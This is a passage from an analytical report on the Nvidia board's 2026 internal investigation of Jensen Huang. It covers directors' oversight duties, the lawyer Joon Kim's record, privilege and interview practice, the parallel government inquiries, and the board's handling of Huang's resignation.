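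This defense works for the sentence alone, but less well for the whole statement, which ended with the board's confidence in "Jensen and his leadership team." That endorsement was unqualified, even though Kim may have to examine how members of that team handled Megaspeed. It gave an easy example to critics such as Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, who told Lin that it was unclear whether "a captive board like this" had the heart to question or sanction Huang.

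The board could have said, just as accurately, that it did not yet know whether anything had been compromised. That would not have given the directors a position to defend. Shareholders have already filed a proposed class action against Nvidia and Huang, Lin reported. If Kim finds that secrets did leak, the shareholders' lawyers will want to know what the directors had read by November 8, and the committee's finding would embarrass its own members.

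### Why directors have to look at sales and compliance

Delaware's duty of oversight is a strong reason for a board not to limit the investigation to Huang's private life and any secrets he gave away, even if it might prefer to. The duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention, and to respond when it does.

The duty is usually called the Caremark duty, after a health care company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a modest settlement in 1996 because he thought the claim was weak. But he also wrote that directors cannot use their ignorance of a problem as a defense if they never set up a way for such information to reach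 them.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to create a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either way, the shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, which is why these claims usually fail. Directors still take them seriously, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

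Since 2019 the courts have been more willing to let such cases proceed when the law in question is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit because the board appeared to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety. Two years later, the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the two crashes of the 737 MAX. The judge found it reasonable to infer that the board had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of investigating the plane's safety. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

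Export controls are plausibly as important to Nvidia as food safety was to Blue Bell, because they determine which of its best products it can sell and to whom. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer in its first 33 years, according to AsiaOne, but its nominating committee's duties include trade compliance, so it does have a reporting system of some kind. A shareholder would therefore probably argue that the directors ignored warnings.

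There were warnings before October. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, a senator wrote that it was unclear whether public reports and indictments about diverted chips had prompted any public scrutiny by Nvidia's board. The senator asked whether the audit committee agreed that illegal diversion of products worth billions of dollars was a material concern, and wanted answers by June 18. The letter makes it difficult for the directors to argue that the subject first came up in November, though it does not prove that anyone at Nvidia broke the law.

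Huang's testimony connected the personal and commercial questions. Gerut reports that Huang told senators he had continued the relationship with Alice Huang after Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list and after he learned that Singapore's authorities had detained her. To judge whether Huang had a conflict of interest, Kim needs the sales records to find out who decided to supply Megaspeed, who decided to stop, and whether Huang took part in either decision. Kim could also use those records to test Huang's claim that Nvidia did not knowingly sell restricted chips to customers it believed would divert them.

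A broad mandate takes longer to carry out and creates documents that prosecutors and shareholders may later try to obtain. It also opens the directors' own work to scrutiny, and the subjects reported from the December notice do not include the board's supervision of export compliance. If Kim finds that Nvidia's checks on customers failed, he would ordinarily ask what the directors knew about those checks, but it is unclear from the published description whether he may.

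### What McDonald's missed in its first investigation

McDonald's learned in October 2019 that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had a relationship with an employee, which company policy forbade. The board hired outside lawyers, who interviewed them both and searched Easterbrook's phone. He told the lawyers he had had no other relationships with employees. The board dismissed him within weeks but classed the dismissal as "without cause," so he kept stock awards worth tens of millions of dollars.

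In July 2020 an employee reported another relationship, and McDonald's investigated again, this time searching its email servers. According to the lawsuit it filed that August, it found evidence of sexual relationships with three more employees in the year before Easterbrook left. It also found that he had approved a stock grant worth hundreds of thousands of dollars for one of them. He had deleted the messages from his phone, but copies had remained on the servers.

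The lawyers in 2019 had correctly found that the relationship they were investigating was real, but they had not searched the obvious place for evidence of others. The board then relied largely on Easterbrook's word when it set the terms of his departure.

Correcting the mistake took sixteen months of litigation. Easterbrook argued that McDonald's could not claim he had deceived it, because the evidence was on its own servers when it signed the agreement. The judge let the case go ahead, and in December 2021 Easterbrook returned cash and stock worth more than $105 million. McDonald's recovered the money only because somebody came forward and the emails had survived. Meanwhile, some investors campaigned against re-electing the company's chairman. The SEC later found that McDonald's had not properly explained to shareholders that it had used its discretion to let Easterbrook keep the stock.

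Nvidia's investigation covers Huang's relationships with other employees, which avoids one of the mistakes McDonald's made. According to Fortune, one of these employees reported directly to him, so Kim should check whether the relationship affected anyone's pay or promotion. The promise to examine all available information should mean searching company servers as well as phones, but Nvidia has not said what Kim can search.

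Nvidia's board has already relied on Huang's word to some extent, vouching for his candor on November 23 after "a series of discussions and meetings" with him. It may have checked his answers against documents, but the announcement does not mention any. McDonald's directors also accepted what Easterbrook told them, and changed their minds after someone read his email.

In January 2023, in a shareholder suit over the McDonald's affair, a Delaware judge ruled that executives, within the areas they manage, owe the duty of oversight as well as directors. He allowed a claim to proceed against the former head of human resources over his handling of sexual harassment complaints. He later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problems they knew about. The ruling on executives gives Kim another reason to investigate below Huang's level, for instance why hotline reports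 about Puri never reached the right people.

### The National Security and Export Control Committee

In its November 23 announcement, Nvidia also said that the board had recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee. The committee consists only of independent directors and oversees trade compliance and national security risks. It was hiring its own lawyers with national security experience, who would bring in expert advisers. Nvidia did not name the committee's members.

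The investigation committee's job is to establish what Huang and others did and whether they broke any rules. The National Security and Export Control Committee is meant to reduce the risk of future violations, for example by making sure that Nvidia knows who its customers are and where its chips end up. It could do this even if Kim cleared everyone, because chips can reach China without any misconduct at Nvidia.

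The investigation committee needs to know why Nvidia supplied Megaspeed, and the National Security and Export Control Committee needs to know which checks failed so that it can replace them. It is less clear which committee should handle the shipments in Taiwan. Nvidia is reviewing them for compliance with US rules, which resembles an investigation of past conduct, but the result may determine whether it can keep supplying the same buyers. Dina treats export controls as part of the board's investigation, while Ortutay writes of "investigations" in the plural. Nvidia's public statements do not make clear which committee is in charge.

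If both committees investigate the same sales, two sets of lawyers will interview the same employees and may reach different conclusions, but if each leaves the sales to the other, nobody will investigate them properly. The more serious danger is that the board hands the export question entirely to the National Security and Export Control Committee. Kim would then investigate only the relationships, and a committee set up to improve future compliance might see little point in working out who was responsible for earlier failures. It would be better for Kim to establish the facts about past sales and share them as he goes, so that that committee can fix urgent problems without waiting for his final report.

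The nominating committee also keeps a role. Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to that committee, although the National Security and Export Control Committee now oversees trade compliance. If the officer discovered a suspicious shipment from last year, they would therefore have to report it to three committees.

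## Hiring the lawyer and carrying out the investigation

### Joon Kim's record

Kim has to find the answers about Huang, however Nvidia's committees divide the questions. He has moved between prosecution and private practice since 1997, when he joined the New York law firm Cleary Gottlieb. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Joon H. Kim*, a profile from before his latest move, he left in 2000 for six years as a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, returned to Cleary, and went back to the prosecutor's office in 2013. He became deputy to the US Attorney, Preet Bharara. After the Trump administration fired Bharara in March 2017, Kim ran the office until January 2018. He began a third stint at Cleary that spring, Associated Press (2018) reported.

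As acting US Attorney, Kim supervised about 220 prosecutors. Their work included economic espionage, trade secret theft, Iran sanctions evasion, and a corruption case involving African officials and a Chinese energy conglomerate. Sanctions cases resemble export control cases, since both often depend on whether a seller knew where the goods or money would end up. But the profile lists no export control case, and the chip rules are technical enough that Kim will probably need a specialist.

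Kim is best known for investigating Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. In March 2021 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, appointed Kim and Anne Clark, an employment lawyer, to investigate the sexual harassment allegations against him. In five months they interviewed 179 people, gathered more than 74,000 documents and questioned Cuomo under oath for 11 hours. They concluded that he had harassed eleven women. Cuomo denied it but announced his resignation a week after James published their report. His lawyers accused Kim of bias because Kim had helped investigate Cuomo's administration as a prosecutor. Local prosecutors later declined to bring charges or dropped them.

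Kim was evidently willing to reach a harsh conclusion about a powerful man, and he did it quickly. But James's office had given him the power to compel testimony and documents by subpoena, which he doesn't have at Nvidia. The company can order its employees to cooperate and dismiss those who refuse, but Alice Huang, Megaspeed and former Nvidia executives such as Puri can decline unless a contract obliges them to help.

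A less famous case is closer to this one because Kim worked for a committee that had to judge the sitting head of its own organization. A special committee of the board of the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, hired his team at Cleary to investigate harassment and the agency's workplace culture. More than 500 people contacted the team. The FDIC published the team's report in May 2024. It criticized the agency's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, who said within two weeks that he would step down.

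In private practice, Kim has represented both companies and executives. He represented Nissan while the Justice Department and the SEC investigated alleged misconduct by its former chief executive, Carlos Ghosn. His clients have also included the chief executive of a major technology company and the founder of a large hedge fund, both facing fraud investigations. This mix is normal for a former prosecutor, and it helps him anticipate what Huang's lawyers will do. He may also want more executives as clients, but boards would be less likely to hire him for future investigations if his report turned out to have missed something.

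### What Wachtell usually does for boards

Kim joined Wachtell in October 2026, AsiaOne reported, less than six weeks before Nvidia's directors hired him. The firm had recently lost some of its leading litigators to a rival, according to *Judicial Notice (08.02.26)* (Lat, 2026). Wachtell is small for a leading Wall Street firm and has a single office. It can hire contractors to read documents, but a case like this also needs experienced lawyers who have worked together. Kim is the only member of the team Nvidia has named.

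Wachtell became known for helping boards fight off takeovers. Its co-founder Martin Lipton invented the poison pill, which shrinks a hostile bidder's stake by letting the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if the bidder acquires too much of the company. Wachtell's lawyers know well what a Delaware judge will ask about a committee's independence. The firm is also rich enough to survive offending a client, with average profits of more than $12 million per partner last year.

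The case against the firm is that boards are its clients, and it has spent decades defending them against discontented shareholders. In a 2010 memo quoted by AsiaOne, Lipton warned that such inquiries "can take on a life of their own" and recommended avoiding expensive, open-ended ones, which can deepen a crisis. That is reasonable advice about cost, but it would be bad for Nvidia if Kim took it as a reason to investigate only the affair and not the sales records. However, a 16-year-old memo by another lawyer is weak evidence of what Kim will do, and the subjects Nvidia disclosed on December 4 suggest that he has not kept the inquiry narrow.

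The firm's investigation of the Phoenix Suns is better evidence. The National Basketball Association hired Wachtell after a 2021 news report about misconduct at the team. The firm's lawyers interviewed 320 people and reviewed more than 80,000 documents. The league published their report in September 2022, then fined the team's majority owner, Robert Sarver, $10 million and suspended him for a year. But Wachtell's client was the league, which had less to lose from a damaging report than the team did. Nvidia's directors are paying for a report that could damage their own company and embarrass them.

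Wachtell also represents OpenAI, a very large buyer of Nvidia's chips, so it has some interest in staying on good terms with both companies. Kim's closest known link to Nvidia is through Sequoia Capital, which he represented at Cleary in litigation over the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. Nvidia director Mark Stevens once helped run Sequoia, but he left years before FTX failed, and the case had nothing to do with Nvidia.

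Earlier work by Wachtell for Nvidia or one of its directors would be a more serious problem. Reuters named seven of the firm's clients, and Nvidia was not among them, but the list was only a sample. Nvidia did not say in its one-sentence announcement of the hiring whether Wachtell had done such work. The board could settle the question with a brief statement.

Stanciuc relayed the spokesman's assurance that Huang would take no part in choosing counsel, but that assurance does not cover anyone else at the company. A company's in-house lawyers often draw up the list of firms from which the board chooses, and it is unclear whether Teter's legal department did so here.

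### How the investigation proceeds

Nvidia has documented little of the investigation beyond hiring the lawyer. The table lists the usual stages of such an investigation and the public evidence for each as of December 6.

| Stage | Usual practice | Public evidence at Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The committee signs a letter with the law firm that names the client and the task | The directors announced the hiring on November 10 but published no letter |
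| Preservation | The company orders employees to keep all relevant records | A senator demanded this on December 3; Nvidia has published no order of its own |
| Collection | The lawyers copy email, messages and business records | Nvidia has disclosed how it handled past internal reports about Puri, so someone has reviewed them |
| Forensic help | Technical experts examine phones and computers | None |
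| Interviews | The lawyers question witnesses, usually leaving the main subject until late | The board has described its own talks with Huang, but no interviews by Kim |
| Report | The lawyers present their findings to the committee | None, though Nvidia disclosed some problems on December 4 |

The engagement letter matters more than usual because Huang is a director again. Under Delaware law, directors can ordinarily see the legal advice that a company's lawyers give its board. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery explained that a board can exclude a director from legal advice by openly forming a committee with its own lawyers, and can also withhold advice once the director clearly has opposing interests. Huang should therefore have no right to Kim's interview notes, provided that the letter makes the committee or the independent directors the client rather than Nvidia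 as a whole.

The company should begin preserving records within hours. It sends employees a legal hold, a written order to delete nothing relevant, and its technical staff switch off any automatic deletion. A person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that he would demand the preservation of all related records, "no matter how tangential you may deem them to be," according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). By then the investigation was almost four weeks old, and Nvidia should have issued its own legal hold long before.

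Some evidence may already be gone. Huang told House members that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Deleting old messages is not in itself a crime, but Kim needs to find out when Huang began doing it and whether he continued after October 29, when he had good reason to expect an investigation.

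Deleted messages sometimes survive in a backup, on a company server or on the other person's phone. Forensic examiners therefore copy a device's entire contents instead of relying on its owner to hand over what seems relevant. If Huang used an app that stores messages only on the users' phones, the remaining copy may be on Alice Huang's phone, and Reuters could not locate her.

The examiners also have to consider whether anyone tampered with Huang's devices. He told the House that he did not believe Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to them. When members pressed him, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and his devices, in Shanghai in 2024. An examiner can look for spyware or unusual data transfers, but after two years the logs may be incomplete and Huang may have replaced the phone, so finding nothing would be mildly reassuring at best.

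Nvidia's own security staff hold much of the technical evidence. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, announced that the chief security officer would now report directly to him. That may improve security, but it gives the subject of the investigation more authority over the people who keep the access logs. Kim should have outside experts copy those logs before the change has any effect.

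Who hires the experts also matters. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers suing over the breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the firm was already working for the bank under an ordinary business contract, and the court concluded that the firm would have produced a similar report anyway. Kim can reduce the risk of a similar order by hiring his own experts for this investigation alone.

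Evidence in China is harder to get. A 2021 Chinese law forbids people and companies in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without the government's permission. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its employees. Kim would take a serious risk by sending anyone there to ask about a suspected intelligence agent.

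### Interviews and the Upjohn warning

Before any interview with an Nvidia employee, Kim should explain that he represents the committee, not the employee. He should add that the conversation is confidential, but that the committee alone decides whether to disclose it, including to prosecutors. Lawyers call this an Upjohn warning. Without it, an employee might reasonably think that Kim was his own lawyer and later try to keep the conversation secret.

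The name comes from *Upjohn v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. Upjohn, a drug company, discovered that a foreign subsidiary had paid officials to win business, and its general counsel sent questionnaires to managers around the world. The US tax authorities demanded the answers. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege can cover what ordinary employees, as well as top executives, tell a company's lawyers. The privilege keeps these communications from being disclosed without the client's consent, but it does not cover the facts themselves. If a salesperson tells Kim that she warned her manager about Megaspeed, a prosecutor may be unable to get Kim's notes but can still ask her whether she gave that warning.

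At Broadcom, another California chip company, finance chief William Ruehle spoke in 2006 to lawyers who were investigating how the company had dated its stock options. The same law firm was representing him personally in shareholder suits. He did not remember any warning, and the lawyers had no written record of one, which contributed to a long dispute over a routine interview. When prosecutors charged him, the trial judge barred them from using what he had said. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2009 because Ruehle had known the lawyers would pass the information to Broadcom's auditors, so he had not been speaking in confidence.

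Kim should keep such a record for every witness, and especially for Huang, who is used to Nvidia's lawyers working on his instructions. Employees who fear prosecution will probably want their own lawyers, and some may refuse to talk. Others have their careers to consider, since about 60 people report directly to Huang, according to NPR, and Stanciuc notes that three of Huang's relatives work at the company. Kim can promise witnesses that he will report any retaliation to the committee, but not that Huang will never find out who said what.

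Investigators usually interview the main subject after they have read the documents and spoken to other witnesses, so they can confront him with what they found. Nvidia's board held its own talks with Huang within two weeks of hiring Kim, and Congress questioned him at length soon afterward. Huang now has a good idea of what investigators want to know. Kim can still interview him again and probably should.

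### Keeping and losing privilege

The work-product doctrine also protects Kim's interview notes. It covers material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, and it is strongest for their own opinions about the evidence. A client generally loses attorney-client privilege by voluntarily telling any outsider what it discussed with its lawyers, but it usually loses work-product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one.

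This makes cooperating with the government risky. If the committee gives the SEC Kim's memo of an interview with a sales manager, shareholders suing Nvidia can ask for the same memo. In *In re Pacific Pictures*, a 2012 decision, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let a party share privileged documents with the government while keeping them from everyone else, even under a confidentiality agreement. Describing the memo orally instead may not protect it. In 2017 a federal judge in Florida found that a law firm had given up protection for interview notes by summarizing them orally for the SEC.

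Kim can still help the government without handing over his notes. Sales orders, shipping records and emails between salespeople were never privileged, and he can point investigators to the important ones. He can also set out the facts without attributing them to particular witnesses. If a party deliberately discloses one privileged document, federal rules require it to disclose others on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider them together.

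Nvidia's auditor, PwC, also needs information, because it relies on written assurances from senior managers and has to know whether those managers are honest. If an auditor learns of a possible illegal act, federal law requires it to make sure that the company's audit committee knows. Kim will therefore have to tell PwC a good deal. Many courts hold that sharing privileged information with an auditor waives attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is safer, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2010, in a case involving Dow Chemical and Deloitte, that an independent auditor is not a company's opponent.

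Shareholders can sometimes obtain privileged material even if the company has never disclosed it to anyone. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Walmart to give a pension fund internal documents, some of them privileged, about how it had investigated suspected bribery in Mexico. The fund had shown good cause, partly because it had no other way to learn what the directors knew. Kim should therefore assume that a judge may one day read any memo he writes. Some lawyers respond to that risk by writing very little down, which would make it hard for the committee to prove that its investigation was thorough.

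### The classified evidence

Kim may never see the intelligence that started the case. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance and a specific reason to see it, and the agency that holds the material decides whether the reason is good enough. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. Kim would have handled classified cases as acting US Attorney, but that access ended with the job. If he hired a lawyer who has a clearance, the agency would still have to accept that lawyer's reason for seeing the material.

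Agencies are cautious because a conclusion about a suspected agent can reveal how they reached it. If the evidence came from an intercepted call, anyone who read the transcript could work out whose phone the government was tapping. If the government showed Kim such evidence, he could not repeat it to directors who lacked clearances or put it in a report for shareholders.

The government could instead give the committee an unclassified summary, but Kim would have to take it largely on trust. The same is true of the official assurances the board relied on when it brought Huang back.

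Kim can establish more from the evidence inside Nvidia, including what Jensen Huang knew that would interest a foreign government, what he sent to Alice Huang, whether she received any company documents and whether he intervened on Megaspeed's behalf. Kim can also find out whether any official warned anyone at Nvidia about her. Jensen Huang told senators that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information and never received a defensive intelligence briefing about her, which is a government warning that someone may be trying to exploit the recipient. Kim can test the first statement against any surviving messages, though conversations leave no record. He can partly test the second by asking Nvidia's security and government affairs staff.

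If he finds no sign of a leak in the company's records, he should say only that he found none. He probably cannot determine whether Alice Huang worked for the Ministry of State Security.

### Government investigations

Several public bodies are looking into the same events, and all have powers that Kim lacks. Much of what is known about their work comes from press reports that cite unnamed officials.

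| Proceeding | Subject | Status on December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China | Began in 2024; reportedly passed to the Justice Department |
| Justice Department | The same | Unconfirmed; no public charges |
| FBI | A related matter involving Huang | Mentioned by Trump; unconfirmed |
| SEC | Statements to investors, and accounting | Reported to be at an early stage; unconfirmed |
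| California's attorney general | Nvidia | Under way, according to the Associated Press |
| House committees | Alice Huang, Megaspeed and espionage risks | Questioned Huang on December 1 and released the transcript |
| Senate Banking Committee | Export controls and chip smuggling | Heard Huang on December 3; wants Lutnick on December 17 |
| Investors' lawsuit | Claims against Nvidia and Huang | Proposed class action |

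Kim may also have to investigate the history of the Commerce Department's inquiry. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) summarizes a New York Times account based on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the department's investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. The Justice Department later requested the case and took it over. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the Times's more pointed version, in which the inquiry stopped after the general counsel's contact.

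A company's lawyer may contact investigators for ordinary reasons, and the order of events does not prove the call stopped anything. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book," and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But Kim can ask Teter why he made contact, who told him to and whether Huang knew. Until Kim has the answers, it would be better for someone other than Teter to handle Nvidia's dealings with the government over Megaspeed.

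A criminal investigation could help by reaching people and records that Kim cannot. Prosecutors can subpoena banks, seize phones with a warrant and ask Singapore for assistance, but they do not have to share the results with him. They may also ask him to postpone an interview so that they can question the witness first, which could delay the committee for months.

The Justice Department gives companies credit for cooperation if they identify the people involved in wrongdoing, and it does not require them to waive privilege. Kim still has to keep prosecutors from directing his investigation. In 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan found that prosecutors had effectively outsourced their investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's own lawyers. A trader who had to talk to those lawyers or lose his job had therefore given compelled testimony, which prosecutors cannot use against him. If Kim let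 prosecutors choose his witnesses and questions, he could damage their case as well as the committee's independence.

The shipments in Taiwan, which Nvidia is now re-examining, add some time pressure. The Commerce Department reduces penalties for companies that report their own export violations, but generally only if they come forward before the government learns of the violation from another source and starts to investigate. Nvidia can make an initial report and supply the details later, so the committee can act quickly and still investigate carefully.

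Even less is public about the FBI. Trump said on November 9 that it was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, according to Public Trust Tracker. He also said he had not heard that Huang had done anything wrong. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation. Huang told the House that the government had never debriefed him about Alice Huang, which, if true, means counterintelligence officers had not yet asked him what he told her.

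The SEC's reported inquiry is civil, so it could lead to fines or a ban on serving as an executive or director, but not to prison. The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency may be assessing whether Nvidia misled investors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Interim CEO; WSJ Reports SEC Inquiry* (2026). The New York Times later reported that the agency was also looking at Nvidia's accounting practices, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The SEC considers a company's own investigation when deciding how severely to treat the company. The directors therefore have good reason to let Kim be thorough and to share his work with the agency, though shareholders may then obtain it.

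### Huang's testimony and the lawsuits

Congress has produced the most detailed public evidence so far. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that Huang answered House members' questions in private and under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1. The House committees released the 253-page transcript on December 4. By their count, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times.

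A bad memory does not prove concealment, and the members asked many questions. The transcript is still valuable to Kim because Huang made claims that Kim can check against Nvidia's files. Huang testified, for example, that he learned only afterward that the company had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. If he received an email about it beforehand, Kim should be able to find it. Huang also said that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling. Kim can read the inspectors' reports and ask whether Megaspeed knew about the visits in advance.

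Two days later Huang told senators that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. His written statement said that Nvidia would continue to investigate Megaspeed and had "teams of people looking at this issue." He did not mention Kim or the investigation committee. If those teams report to management, they answer to Huang while examining the same customer as Kim. They could save Kim time by finding records, but he should interview the important witnesses before they do.

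The hearings also create problems. Other witnesses can now read Huang's account and adjust theirs to match it, and his lawyers will be reluctant to let him correct a sworn answer. Nvidia has started rechecking its disclosures in light of what Huang and Teter told Congress, Bomey reported, which takes time from people Kim needs.

Senator Pete Ricketts has called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. If any of them testify before Kim finishes, senators will ask what he has found, and Congress does not consider itself bound by attorney-client privilege. The directors could refuse to answer, but that would look as if they were hiding something. Lutnick's testimony might be more helpful to the independent committee, because he could explain what his department knew about Alice Huang and whether anyone told Nvidia. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena if he does not appear voluntarily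 on December 17.

The investors' lawsuit is less urgent. In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the stock in a given period, typically claiming that the company's false statements inflated the price. Under a 1995 law, shareholders in most such federal cases cannot demand documents until the judge has decided whether to dismiss the case, though the company must preserve them. Kim therefore has some time before the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for the same emails. His findings could later help them show that Nvidia's October description of Huang's contacts with Alice Huang was misleading and that someone at the company knew it.

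A derivative suit would be more awkward for the committee. Any damages would go to Nvidia, and the likely defendants would include directors accused of ignoring warnings about smuggling. Some of those directors may be supervising Kim. If so, they would be overseeing the collection of evidence that a court could use against them, and the board would have to replace them on the committee or have someone else investigate their conduct.

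## Deciding whether the chief executive stays during the investigation

Nvidia's chief executive has authority over most of Kim's witnesses and over the staff who keep the company's records. The board therefore had to decide early whether Huang should stay in charge while Kim investigated him, and it changed its decision twice in fifteen days.

### A board's options

A board can let the chief executive keep all his duties, bar him from certain decisions (recusal), put him on leave, accept his resignation or dismiss him.

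| Option | Witnesses | Records | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties | Employees answer questions about the person who sets their pay | He keeps his access, and his authority over the staff who run the systems | Little disruption, unless the findings force him out later |
| Recusal | Employees still report to him on everything else | The company can block his access to the relevant files | Decisions slow down in the areas he gives up |
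| Leave | Employees can speak more freely, but know he may return | The company can suspend his accounts and collect his devices | An interim chief may put off large decisions |
| Resignation | Employees have less to fear, but he can refuse to be a witness himself | His access ends, though he may keep a personal phone | The board needs a successor, and staff or investors may leave |
| Dismissal | As with resignation, but he is more likely to be hostile | As with resignation | As with resignation, often with a dispute over money |

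Keeping the chief executive at work is reasonable when the allegation is weak or he looks like the victim, but he might interfere, or witnesses might think he will. In the summer of 2018 the broadcaster CBS kept Leslie Moonves in office while two law firms investigated allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. He left about six weeks after the first allegations, after more women came forward. According to a draft of the lawyers' report that The New York Times described that December, he had deleted many text messages and handed over his son's iPad instead of his own. Putting him on leave would not have prevented this by itself, since he had the devices, but the board could have demanded them on the first day.

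Recusal works best when the problem is narrow, such as a single contract. At Nvidia, Huang would have had to recuse himself from Megaspeed, export compliance, lobbying over the chip rules and the pay of every likely witness, which together make up a large part of his job.

A leave of absence suits a board that does not yet know what happened. The chief executive keeps his job and usually his pay, while employees temporarily report to someone else. Nvidia never announced a leave for Huang, and it is not publicly known whether the directors considered one.

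A resignation is quick and avoids a fight, but the company loses much of its leverage over the person it is investigating. It can keep some by leaving the financial terms open. Bernard Looney resigned as chief executive of the oil company BP in 2023 after admitting that he had not been fully open about relationships with colleagues. BP made its finance chief the interim chief executive and left Looney's final pay undecided. Three months later the board concluded that Looney had knowingly misled it, dismissed him without notice and withheld pay and shares worth up to £32.4 million.

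Dismissal is hard to justify before an investigation has found anything, unless the known facts already show that the chief executive broke a clear rule. Under Delaware law, directors can dismiss a chief executive, but only shareholders can remove a director. If Nvidia's board had fired Huang, he could have remained a director until the next annual election.

### The resignation and the interim leadership

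On November 8 the directors left Huang with full duties. They expressed confidence in him in the same statement that opened the investigation, and the only announced restriction was that he would not help choose the law firm. A few weeks' leave would have been more fitting, even though the directors could argue that a person targeted by a foreign service is a victim. They were promising to investigate whether secrets had leaked, and Huang had just admitted to conduct he had kept from them.

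The arrangement lasted three days. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* describes subsequent reports of further affairs, including one with an executive who reported to Huang. Those reports made it much harder to treat the matter as private, because a chief executive influences his subordinates' pay and promotions. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Newsweek that "no one is above company policy, even the CEO."

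Hanson, citing a regulatory filing, reports that the board accepted Huang's resignation on November 11. Nvidia announced it the next morning. He immediately gave up his posts as president, chief executive and director, so the other directors did not have to work out how to exclude him from their meetings. Nvidia gave no reason for his departure and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions." Its announcements of his departure and return did not mention his pay or unvested stock.

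Kress became interim chief executive and remained finance chief. She had run Nvidia's finances since 2013, so customers and investors knew her and she didn't need time to learn the business. But the investigation made her an awkward choice. Federal law requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief each to certify its quarterly accounts, and when one person holds both jobs, no other top executive checks the numbers. Kim may also need her as a witness about how Nvidia booked its sales to Megaspeed. Still, Nvidia has not named her as a subject of the investigation, so an employee with information about Huang was better off reporting to her than to him.

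Jones became the first chair in Nvidia's history. A chair usually calls board meetings and sets their agenda, and at many companies the chief executive is also the chair. Giving the role to an outside director is a standard way to limit a powerful founder, although Jones had by then served alongside Huang for 33 years.

### The board's refusal to bring him back

Within a week, on the morning of November 17, Huang wrote on X that he had made serious mistakes in his personal life and would be honored to return to his job if the directors thought it best for the company, its shareholders and employees, and the country.

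Jones answered that afternoon, before Kress presented the quarterly results. He told analysts that the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO." The board had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a successor, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). Jones said the directors had acted deliberately and had "every confidence" in Kress, a phrase he also used about Huang six days later.

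Jones also gave the first official reason for the departure. He said Huang had resigned voluntarily after it emerged that his private conduct did not meet Nvidia's "code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms." But in its late-filing notice of December 4, Nvidia said it was still examining whether Huang's relationships had violated that code. Jones may have meant only that Huang had fallen short of the code's spirit. Otherwise, the chair had announced a conclusion that the investigation had not yet reached.

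He would not take questions about the resignation or the investigation. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* that none of the eight analysts on the call pressed him or asked about Megaspeed. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest by asking how Nvidia would keep its staff during the change of leadership. Kress replied that employees had "diverse opinions" and that it was otherwise business as usual.

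The refusal helped Kim because employees deciding whether to talk about Huang had now heard the chair say publicly that Huang was not coming back. The phrase "does not intend" left the directors legally free to change their minds, but few employees would have expected them to do so within a week.

### The campaign for Huang's return

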